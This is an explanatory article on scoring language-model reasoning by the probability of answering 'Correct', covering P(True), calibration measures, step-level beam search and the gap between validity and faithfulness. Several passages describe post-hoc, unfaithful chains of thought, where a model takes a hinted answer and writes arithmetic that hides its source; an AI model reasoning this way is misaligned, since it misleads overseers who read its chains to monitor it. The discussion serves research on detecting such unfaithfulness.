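# Scoring the faithfulness of generated reasoning by a language model's probability of answering "correct"

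## The question, the score and two meanings of "faithful"

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can grade reasoning as well as write it. In a common set-up, a researcher shows a model a question and some step-by-step reasoning, asks whether the reasoning is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and records the probability that the model gives to (A) as a correctness score. Developers use such scores to choose among several solutions, or to discard a bad step before the model builds on it. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposition Enhances Reasoning via Self-Evaluation Guided Decoding*, applied the method to single steps and called the result a "faithfulness score". In research on explaining models, however, "faithful" usually means that the stated reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer. It is not obvious that one number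 can measure both correctness and this kind of faithfulness.

### From next-token probabilities to a score

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. For example, given the opening "So long and thanks for", a model assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of" (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*). To write text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

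The probabilities come from raw scores called logits, which can be any real number. The network computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a four-word vocabulary, "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

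This is enough to turn a language model into a classifier. Instead of letting the model write on freely, one can compare the probabilities of two particular next tokens, for example "positive" and "negative" after a prompt that asks about the sentiment of a sentence. The same trick works for a step of reasoning:

```
Question: A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each, then sells
20 rolls. How many rolls are left?
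Step 1: The baker made 3 × 12 = 36 rolls.
Is step 1:
(A) Correct
(B) Incorrect
Step 1 is: (
```

The open bracket at the end makes it very likely that the next token will be A or B. Suppose the model's logit for A is 2.0 and its logit for B is 0.5. The score is then

e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82.

This calculation leaves out every token except A and B, although the others always get a little probability in practice. Researchers can instead include them in the total and use the raw probability of A, as Xie and colleagues do. If the other tokens together added 1.0 to the denominator, the probability of A would be 0.74 instead of 0.82. The difference is small when the prompt steers the model firmly toward the two letters.

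Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a nearly identical lettered format, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", to have models assess proposed answers, and they named the resulting probability P(True). In related work on multiple-choice questions, they point out that the same answer can take many forms ("Washington", or "George Washington, the first US president"), so its probability is spread over many wordings. A lettered option avoids this problem because it is a single token. The correctness score is therefore also a different quantity from the probability that the model would have written the step itself. A true but oddly worded sentence can get a high score even if the model was unlikely to write it.

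### What the question is about

These scores usually assess a chain of thought (also called a "reasoning chain" or "rationale"), the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer or in support of it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this formally. Given a query *q* and a prompt *p* such as "let's think step by step", a model produces a sequence of steps (*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₜ), which then yields a final answer *a*. Early users got such chains by putting worked examples in the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers now train models to produce them by default.

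The generator is the model that writes the chain, and the verifier is the model that answers the question about correctness. They can be different models, but often they are one model given two prompts, as in the work of Xie and colleagues. This is called self-evaluation.

A researcher can ask the verifier whether a final answer, a single step or a whole chain is correct, and these questions can have different answers. In the baker example, suppose a chain runs "3 × 12 = 34, and 34 − 20 = 14, so 14 rolls are left." The subtraction is right given the line before it, but the multiplication is wrong, so the chain as a whole and its final answer are wrong. Another chain might run "3 × 12 = 38, and 38 − 20 = 16, so 16 rolls are left." Both steps contain errors, but the final answer is correct.

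Lucky chains of that sort are common on hard problems. A survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, reports that invalid chains with correct answers reached 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, in a 2024 benchmark called ProcessBench. The rate may well be lower for current models than for those of 2024. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a score for an answer as a score for the reasoning that precedes it.

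If each of ten steps independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole chain has only a 60% chance of containing no error. A verifier that answers both questions well should therefore give a long chain a lower score than it gives the chain's typical step. What counts as a step is also somewhat arbitrary. Lee and Hockenmaier describe methods that split chains at sentences or at blank lines, so the size of a step depends on the writing style the generator learned in training.

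### Calibration and discrimination

The 0.82 in the example above is the probability of a token. One has to check against labelled examples whether it is also the probability that the step is correct. If it is, the score is well calibrated, meaning that 80% of the items that score 0.8 are correct. Discrimination is a separate property, which measures how well the score ranks correct items above incorrect ones, whatever the absolute values.

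A score can have one without the other. Here is a verifier's output for four steps, two of them correct:

| Step | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.99 | yes |
| Q | 0.97 | yes |
| R | 0.95 | no |
| S | 0.93 | no |

The ranking is perfect, since both correct steps score higher than both incorrect ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The table has four such pairs, and the correct step scores higher in all of them, so the AUROC is 1.0, compared with 0.5 for chance. But the scores are badly calibrated, since they average 0.96 while only half the steps are correct.

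Another common measure, the Brier score, combines the two properties. It is the average squared gap between the score and the truth (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better. For these four steps it is 0.44. A verifier that gave every step 0.5 would get 0.25, which Kadavath and colleagues give as the chance level for a choice between two options. It would also be perfectly calibrated on this set, because half the steps are correct, but its AUROC would be 0.5, meaning it can't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

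Which property matters depends on the use. To choose the best of several candidate chains, a developer needs only the order to be right, and the verifier in the table would work very well. To reject everything below a fixed threshold, or to report the score to a user as a level of confidence, the developer needs the values to be accurate as probabilities. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the same verifier would accept all four steps.

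Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax changes the scores. At a temperature of 2, the baker score of 0.82 falls to 0.68, and at 0.5 it rises to 0.95. As long as the score compares only A and B, using the same temperature for every item never changes the order of the scores. Adjusting the temperature may therefore partly correct a verifier's poor calibration, but it can't improve its ranking.

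### Valid, plausible, faithful

All of this assumes a definition of "correct" for reasoning. A step is valid if it is right given the question and the steps before it. Lee and Hockenmaier find two versions of this idea in the literature. In work on facts and common sense, a valid step usually follows from the earlier steps, or at least does not contradict them. In mathematics and logic, a valid step gets the calculation or the inference right. For a whole chain, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) requires that each step be correct under the rules of its subject and that the steps agree with each other and with the conclusion. It recommends mechanical checks wherever possible, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker. It treats a judge's verdict as weaker evidence, and a correctness score is such a verdict.

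*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans. A subtle error in the middle of an argument can make it invalid but leave it highly plausible, and a valid proof can be too terse to convince more than a few people.

Faithfulness, by contrast, concerns how an explanation relates to the system that produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. A chain of thought is therefore faithful if it reflects what the generator actually based its answer on. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model reached the prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because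 the judge has no reason to doubt it. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by judging the quality of explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Such judgements measure plausibility instead.

A chain of reasoning can be faithful even when its answer is wrong. If a generator makes a multiplication error, writes it down and carries it through to a wrong answer, the chain is invalid but may accurately record how the model reached that answer. A chain can also be unfaithful when its answer is correct. In the collection that Shen and colleagues built, human experts judged 185 of 790 chains with correct answers to be unfaithful, and 189 of 393 chains with wrong answers to be faithful. Given Jacovi and Goldberg's point about human judgement, these labels need some caution, because the experts could not observe the model's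 internal process and relied on visible signs such as skipped steps.

The literature uses "faithful" for both validity and faithfulness. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, work on evaluating reasoning most commonly defines the word as logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is roughly validity plus accuracy about the facts given. Xie and colleagues used the word in this sense when they named their score. The double usage persists. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives one definition of faithful reasoning that compares a model's chain with the true one, and another that requires each step to depend on the step before it. Nwadike and colleagues use "validity" and "faithfulness" separately, which is clearer.

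For example, suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and mentions that a colleague's notes give the answer as 408. The model writes that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68, and that 340 + 68 = 408, so the answer is 408. It does not mention the notes. Every step is valid, and most readers would find the derivation plausible. It is faithful if the arithmetic produced the answer, but not if the model took the answer from the notes and then wrote arithmetic that led to it. Shen and colleagues call the second case post-hoc reasoning, in which a model constructs steps to justify an answer already fixed.

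Models do behave somewhat like this. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options of a multiple-choice question. These changes shifted the models' answers without a corresponding change in their stated reasoning. A correct hint is a harder case than a wrong one, because a derivation of the right answer can be flawless.

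The reasoning could still be faithful even though it doesn't mention the notes. Nwadike and colleagues discuss the objection that reasoning can include the causally relevant steps without being a complete account, so tests should not treat every omitted hint as a sign of unfaithfulness. The notes might have led the model to split up the multiplication in a particular way, and the multiplication might then have produced the answer. Faithfulness may also come in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes, and they would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose.

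The issue has become more pressing as people use chains of thought for more than getting better answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, notes growing interest in reading these chains to interpret and monitor models, and warns that nothing guarantees their faithfulness. Correctness scores take little compute, so they would be very useful for this purpose if they could flag unfaithful chains. If a verifier gives the derivation of 17 × 24 a score of 0.99, is that evidence that the arithmetic, and not the colleague's notes, produced the answer?

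## Asking a model whether a proposed answer is true

Before asking whether a score of 0.99 could reveal where an answer came from, it helps to know how well such scores track plain correctness. Most of the evidence concerns answers, not reasoning. It starts with P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced to test whether a model can recognise which of its own claims are right. They sampled an answer from a model and then placed it in a new prompt like this one:

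```
Question: Which planet has the shortest year?
Proposed Answer: Venus
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

P(True), the probability the model assigns to option (A), should be low here because Mercury has the shortest year. The prompt doesn't identify who proposed the answer, and Kadavath and colleagues note that language models typically have no explicit way to tell their own text from anyone else's, so a model grading its own answer in this format is in effect grading an anonymous one.

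### Why the options are visible and lettered

The format developed from tests on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues used four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts). The models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. The default format of BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language tasks, lists the options without letters, so the model has to write out its choice in full. The models were less well calibrated in that format than when the options were lettered and they only had to produce a letter. Showing the model the options first also avoids the problem of one answer having many wordings.

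When the researchers replaced the last option of each question in MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 worked examples did not help. A model can choose among listed options by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" correctly it has to judge independently that each of the other options is wrong. Grading a single proposed answer requires the same kind of judgement, so the result was a bad sign for self-evaluation.

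The true/false format nevertheless worked well. For each BIG-Bench question, the researchers created two items, one with the correct answer and one with a randomly chosen wrong answer. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on these items, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were near 0 or 1.

### Measuring calibration with one number

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the items into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct items in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

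ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b, and N is the total number of items. Suppose 60 of 100 answers fall in a bin with an average score of 0.90, and 48 of them (80%) are correct. The other 40 fall in a bin with an average score of 0.60, and 26 of them (65%) are correct. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Lower is better, and zero means that the average score equals the fraction correct in every bin.

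Papers differ in how they bin predictions to compute ECE. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins, while *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses bins of equal width. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't guarantee that a score distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy has an ECE of zero.

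### Grading the model's own answers

A model can often reject a randomly chosen wrong option easily, but its own wrong answers are harder to reject because it has already given them enough probability to produce them. Kadavath and colleagues found evidence of this when they had models of each size grade the others' answers. Answers from smaller models were easier to classify, whatever the size of the grader, and larger models were better graders. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a related finding from later experiments, that using a stronger verifier helps more than having the generator grade itself.

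The answers came from five main sources: trivia questions (TriviaQA), filling in a missing word in a passage (Lambada), arithmetic, school-level word problems (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). At first the scores were badly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues call this condition "zero-shot" because the prompt contained no examples from the benchmark itself, though it did contain six handwritten examples of other questions. The largest model's scores still noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones, so the problem was mainly with the scores' values. On arithmetic, nearly all answers scored above 0.5, whether right or wrong.

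Adding 20 graded examples from the same benchmark largely fixed the calibration but improved discrimination less. This makes sense if the examples mostly teach the model how often answers of this kind are right and how sure to be, without making it better at spotting mistakes.

Another change, showing the model five sampled answers to a question before asking whether one of them was true, did improve discrimination. If four of the answers are 37 and the fifth is 40, the disagreement suggests that 40 may be wrong. Performance rose significantly on the tasks with short answers, but less on GSM8K and HumanEval, where answers are long. This is probably because agreement is harder to see in long answers, since two correct programs can differ in nearly every line.

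Overall, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than the average answer, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. Brier scores are harder to compare across model sizes because the small models got almost everything wrong on the difficult tasks, so they could get an excellent Brier score there by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

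The GSM8K results are the most relevant to reasoning. The proposed answer there was a full written solution, which the model had produced after seeing examples with worked steps, so the verifier was reading a chain of thought. But the question was still whether the answer was true, and the researchers marked a solution as correct if its final number was right. A solution with invalid steps would therefore count as true if it happened to reach the right number. A verifier could do well on this test by working out the final number itself and ignoring the steps, so good results on GSM8K don't establish that P(True) detects invalid reasoning.

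### Repairing scores with a temperature

The results above are for models trained only to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on a model trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to produce responses people prefer. RLHF tends to concentrate probability on the responses that earn the most reward, and the resulting model looked very overconfident. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the overconfidence on three evaluations.

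Suppose the logit for (A) is 4 higher than the logit for (B). The true/false score is then 1 / (1 + e^−4) = 0.98. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 reduces the gap to 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 and the score to 1 / (1 + e^−1.6) = 0.83. The correction has worked if about 83% of the answers with that gap are correct.

Changing the temperature can't bring a score from above 0.5 to below it, because dividing a positive gap by any temperature leaves it positive. If a verifier gives 0.98 to a group of answers of which only 30% are correct, no temperature will lower the score to 0.30. One would also have to subtract a constant from the gap, and choosing that constant requires labelled examples from a similar set of questions. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't repair, and developers have since used far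 more reinforcement learning.

### P(True) on newer models

Direct measurements of P(True) on models from 2025 and 2026 are fairly scarce, and they are less encouraging than the results of 2022. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 16 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on three of the same benchmarks. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the GSM8K items here were bare answers. The results for P(True) were as follows, with AUROC first and ECE second:

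| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 0.58 | 0.70 / 0.33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.45 | 0.64 / 0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.52 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.63 | 0.36 / 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.49 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.53 / 0.32 |

P(True) was poorly calibrated in all twelve cases. Its Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.48, worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. How well it ranked answers varied much more. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, it ranked them better than any of the other 15 methods, even though its calibration error was one of the largest. A developer could use it there to pick the best answer, but shouldn't report it to a user as a probability. For the smallest Llama model, the ranking was at or below chance on all three benchmarks.

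These models are very small, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Ou and colleagues also tested the far larger DeepSeek-V3, but they treated it as a black box and report no P(True) for it. Black-box access is a common obstacle because the method needs token probabilities, not just text.

*VL-Calibration* (2026) tested P(True) on visual reasoning with a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B, which takes images as well as text. On average over 12 benchmarks, the model answered 65.2% of the questions correctly, but P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.569 and an ECE of 0.388. Giving every answer a score of 1.0 would have produced a lower ECE, 1 − 0.652 = 0.348. Overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above that figure, so some groups of answers must have received scores that were too low.

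*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test. They collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and applied four methods, including P(True), to the same answers. Only sampling several responses and measuring how often they agreed on the final answer gave well-calibrated scores.

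It is less clear whether larger models still have an advantage. Ou and colleagues found that P(True) worked about 10% better for the larger model in each family. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), which covers four open models and one frontier model, found that size had no systematic effect on how well self-evaluation separates right from wrong answers, although accuracy fell steadily as models got smaller. The second result is based on the best method for each model and dataset, which may hide weaknesses of any single method. It could also reflect an effect that Kadavath and colleagues saw in 2022, where larger models are better graders but the mistakes they have to grade are more plausible.

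Strong models can be bad at judging whether an answer is true. In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 39% of a set of Indian riddles correctly and then judged each of its answers with a "yes" or "no". It confirmed all its correct answers but rejected only 4.3% of the wrong ones, so keeping only the confirmed answers would have raised its accuracy to about 40%. A yes-or-no verdict discards information, and the probabilities behind the verdicts may have ranked the answers better, but a threshold of 0.5 would still have been almost useless.

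### Models trained to reason at length

Many newer models learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, which makes a chain more likely when an automatic check finds that its final answer is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that this encourages overconfident guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a wild guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance. The paper proposes having the model state its confidence along with its answer, and rewarding calibration as well as correctness. This improved on the standard method on tasks similar to those in training.

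*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that ordinary training on text will often leave a model's probabilities calibrated across answers with different meanings. The prediction doesn't extend to models after reinforcement learning, although the theory allows that they might still be calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured an ECE above 0.3 for every model it tested on a set of competition mathematics problems, and found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers made overconfidence worse.

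Other results suggest the opposite. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to state their confidence as a number. The average correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being correct was 0.94 for five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 for the other models. Stated confidence is not P(True), because it is a number the model writes, often a round one, and not a token probability. Still, a model would be unlikely to report its confidence this well if training had destroyed all information about its errors.

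Part of the disagreement probably arises because ECE and AUROC measure different things. Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models on tasks where a computer can check every part of a long answer. They compared reasoning models with otherwise identical models that lacked the reasoning training, and also tested the effect of prompting for a chain of thought. Reasoning improved precision (the share of the output that was correct) by 78% and ECE by 61%, but made AUROC 23% worse. In their statistical analysis, the higher precision accounted for the gain in ECE, and reasoning had no significant further effect. Suppose a model gives every answer a score of 0.95. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, its ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.05, but its scores still don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Most of the scores in this study came from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens,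 so the result applies to P(True) only by analogy, but I still expect a similar pattern wherever scores cluster near 1.

 It is a weak basis for a firm prediction, however, because reasoning models differ a great deal among themselves.

Müller and colleagues saw these differences when they had models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and recorded the letter's probability. After assistant training, many models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, whether or not it was right. Two families of reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, did the same. They settled on an option early in their reasoning, and the final letter repeated it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their chains, and their probabilities stayed more spread out and better calibrated. The researchers suspect the companies' training methods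 explain the difference, but they had no access to the details of those methods.

Once the probabilities have collapsed in this way, more training of the same kind may not restore them. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) sampled many chains for each question and checked the probability of the token that stated the final decision. This probability exceeded 0.99 so often that confidence varied little across the samples. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs, so it had almost no cautious decisions to strengthen.

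The models may contain better information about their errors than these probabilities reveal. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activations of two reasoning models just before they gave their answers. The probe was much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A measure based on internal activations and 50 labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability of the answer's text. Neither study compared its probe with P(True), so they don't show how much of this information a true/false question could bring out.

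A score with a good AUROC may still not help in choosing among several answers to one question. Researchers usually compute AUROC over answers to many questions, so a score can do well by being high on easy questions and low on hard ones. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* therefore also computes AUROC among the answers to a single question. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of choice more directly by having 13 models write two solutions to each problem, pick the better one and state their confidence. When the choice matched the majority verdict of three other models, average confidence was only 0.005 higher than when it did not, and it was lower in 21 of 52 combinations of model and dataset. The three judges often disagreed, which makes the labels noisy, but a difference this small would be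 of little use even with perfect labels.

When a verifier writes out a check of the proposed answer before giving a letter, token probabilities collapse, and the letter's probability may add little information beyond the check's conclusion. A developer can instead run the check several times and score the answer by how often the check ends in "correct". Müller and colleagues obtained well-calibrated scores in essentially this way on multiple-choice questions. Each model reasoned ten times about whether a given option was right, and the score was the level of agreement among its verdicts. This takes about ten times as much computation as a single check, which adds up quickly if the verifier has to judge every step of a chain.

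## Scoring each step of a reasoning chain

Checking every step takes far less compute if the verifier answers with a single letter, without writing out its reasoning. *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023), the October version of the paper that introduced the "faithfulness score" in May, uses such a verifier. A model proposes several versions of each step, and the same model scores them under a different prompt. The search continues mainly from the higher-scoring ones, to drop mistakes before later steps build on them.

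### Reasoning written as a program

Most of the arithmetic experiments use program-aided reasoning, in which the chain is a short computer program. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, introduced the technique. They show a model a few word problems with solutions in Python, and the model then writes a program for a new problem. For the baker problem, it might write:

```
trays = 3
rolls_per_tray = 12
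rolls_sold = 20
rolls_baked = trays * rolls_per_tray
answer = rolls_baked - rolls_sold
```

A Python interpreter runs the program and returns 16. The model has to set up the problem correctly, but it doesn't have to multiply 3 by 12.

With Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, this raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 65.6% to 72.0%. The gain was much larger when Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Ordinary chain of thought then solved 23.1% of the problems, and program-aided reasoning solved 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model wrote nearly the same reasoning for the large numbers as for the small ones, so most of these failures came from the arithmetic. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) developed a very similar method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* and found an average gain of about 12% over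 chain of thought on eight sets of mathematical and financial questions.

The technique is still in use. Lin and Xu (*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, 2025) proved that a code interpreter lets a model use strategies that would be impossible or impractically long in plain text. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) describes newer work that uses reinforcement learning to train models to write and run code repeatedly while they reason.

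Programs also suit step-by-step scoring. Each line is a natural step, so there is less doubt about where to split the chain. The interpreter takes care of the calculations, which leaves the verifier to judge whether each line represents the problem properly. (Running the program also ties the final answer to the written lines, which matters for faithfulness.)

### Two scores for every step

Xie and colleagues define the score of step *t* as

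C(sᵗ) = P(A | prompt, Q, s¹, …, sᵗ)

where Q is the question, s¹ to sᵗ are the steps so far, and the prompt contains a few worked examples of evaluation (five for GSM8K). It is the same kind of lettered question as P(True), asked about a step instead of an answer.

The generator supplies a second number, P(sᵗ), which is the probability that it would write this step after the question and the earlier steps. The search combines the two over the whole chain:

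E(s¹, …, sᵀ) = ∏ P(sᵗ)^λ × C(sᵗ)^(1−λ)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues set it to 0.5, so each step contributes the square root of P × C. Because the formula is a product, one very low factor lowers the whole chain's score, even if the other steps are good.

The paper is inconsistent about λ. In the formula above, λ = 1 means that only the generator's probability counts. In the appendix and the discussion of the experiments, the exponents are reversed, so λ = 1 means that only C counts. The two versions agree at λ = 0.5, so the main results are unaffected, but a reader who relied on the formula would swap two of the results below.

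### The search

Ordinary beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each of them, and retains the highest-scoring ones. Xie and colleagues apply it to whole steps instead of tokens, and they add some randomness:

1. The generator writes *n* possible next steps for each of the *k* chains in the beam. With their settings of *k* = 5 and *n* = 16, this gives 80 candidates.
2. The verifier scores the new step of each candidate, and the algorithm updates the candidate's E.
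3. The algorithm draws *k* of the candidates at random, without replacement, with weights proportional to exp(E/τ).
4. It multiplies the temperature τ by a constant α, which they set to 0.5, and returns to the first stage. It stops after at most 16 steps.

As τ approaches zero, the third stage becomes ordinary beam search, which always keeps the *k* best candidates. Xie and colleagues use that version when they want a single chain. A higher τ gives lower-scoring chains a better chance of surviving, so the chains are more varied. When they want a majority vote, they start at τ = 0.5 for programs and 0.2 for ordinary text, run up to ten searches, and take the most common answer among the surviving chains.

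The decay of τ lets the search explore early and become strict later. E lies between 0 and 1, so at τ = 0.5 the weights can only range from 1 to e² ≈ 7.4. Scores also shrink as chains grow. If every step contributes a factor of 0.8 in one ten-step chain and 0.7 in another, their scores are 0.107 and 0.028. At a constant τ of 0.5, a draw between the two would pick the better chain only 54% of the time. With halving, τ has fallen to about 0.001 by the tenth step, and the draw picks the better chain almost every time.

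Xie and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from drawing among M = *nk* candidates instead of all possible chains. The probability of picking a given chain changes by at most r²(1 − M/|S*|)/M, where |S*| is the number of possible chains and r is the ratio between the upper and lower limits of exp(E/τ). The bound shrinks as M grows, but it is loose at realistic settings. With 80 candidates, it can be as high as 0.68 at τ = 0.5, and at τ = 0.25 it can exceed 1, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

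The candidates are sampled from the generator, so steps with a higher generator probability appear more often, and that probability then raises their E score as well. Even a search that ranks candidates by C alone can choose only among steps that the generator was fairly likely to write.

### A worked example

In one of the paper's problems, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much. Alex weighs 4 × 125 − 2 = 498 pounds, and together they weigh 623. A wrong chain in the paper adds the 2 pounds instead of subtracting them and gets 627.

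The scores in this table are invented, and the wrong chain is a shortened version of the paper's:

| Step | Right chain | P | C | Wrong chain | P | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `grace = 125` | 0.6 | 0.95 | `grace = 125` | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 2 | `alex = 4 * grace - 2` | 0.5 | 0.90 | `alex = 4 * grace + 2` | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 3 | `answer = grace + alex` | 0.8 | 0.95 | `answer = grace + alex` | 0.8 | 0.80 |
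| Product | | 0.24 | 0.81 | | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The generator alone gives the wrong chain a higher probability, 0.29 against 0.24 for the right one. The combined score reverses the order, with √(0.24 × 0.81) = 0.44 for the right chain and √(0.29 × 0.23) = 0.26 for the wrong one. The right chain already scores higher after the second line, 0.51 to 0.32, so the search could drop the wrong chain before it reaches an answer.

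The random draw can still keep the wrong chain. If the algorithm had to keep one of these two finished chains, it would keep the right one 59% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 81% at τ = 0.125, the value after two halvings.

The actual wrong chain in the paper has five lines. It stores 2 in a variable called `alex_weight` and 4 in another called `weight_multiplier`, and its fourth line mistakenly adds the 2 to four times Grace's weight. In the comments it wrote with its verdicts, Codex criticised the second line, where the variable name is misleading, and the last line, but described the mistaken fourth line as a correct formula. A low total can therefore indicate that a chain is wrong without showing where the error is.

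GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, did better on the same chain, giving the fourth line a lower score than Codex did and the last line a higher one. Its token probabilities were not available, so Xie and colleagues prompted it three times for a verdict of 0 or 1 and averaged the results. One of its three explanations still described the fourth line as correct.

### What counts as a correct step

For reasoning in ordinary text, the evaluation prompt puts the same question after every step:

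```
# Is the above step of reasoning:
# (A) Correct
# (B) Incorrect
```

The worked examples give a letter, sometimes followed by a brief reason. Because the letter comes first, the score is fixed before the verifier writes any explanation, so a good explanation can't improve it.

The worked examples also teach the verifier what "correct" means. In one of them, Allison buys CDs at $7 each, pays $4 for shipping the whole order, and gets a bill for $60. The right answer is 8 CDs. The first two columns below give the steps in shortened form and the letters that Xie and colleagues assigned. The other two separate two possible meanings of "correct":

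| Step | Letter | Follows from what came before? | Right for the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each CD costs $7 | A | yes | yes |
| There is a further charge of $4 | A | yes | yes |
| Each CD costs 7 + 4 = $11 in total | B | no | no |
| 60 / 11 = 5.45 | B | yes | no |
| The answer is 5 | A | yes | no |

The last two steps both follow from the line before (if one accepts rounding down to whole CDs), and both are wrong only because the $11 is wrong. Yet the division gets a (B), which reflects overall correctness, while the final answer gets an (A), which reflects local validity, with a note that the number of CDs is incorrect.

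Most of the other examples follow the local rule. One program computes the wrong area for a torn sheet of paper, but the line that returns this area still gets an (A). In another, the chain assumes the comedy *Scary Movie* is frightening, and the conclusion that it raises viewers' adrenaline gets an (A) because only the earlier step was wrong.

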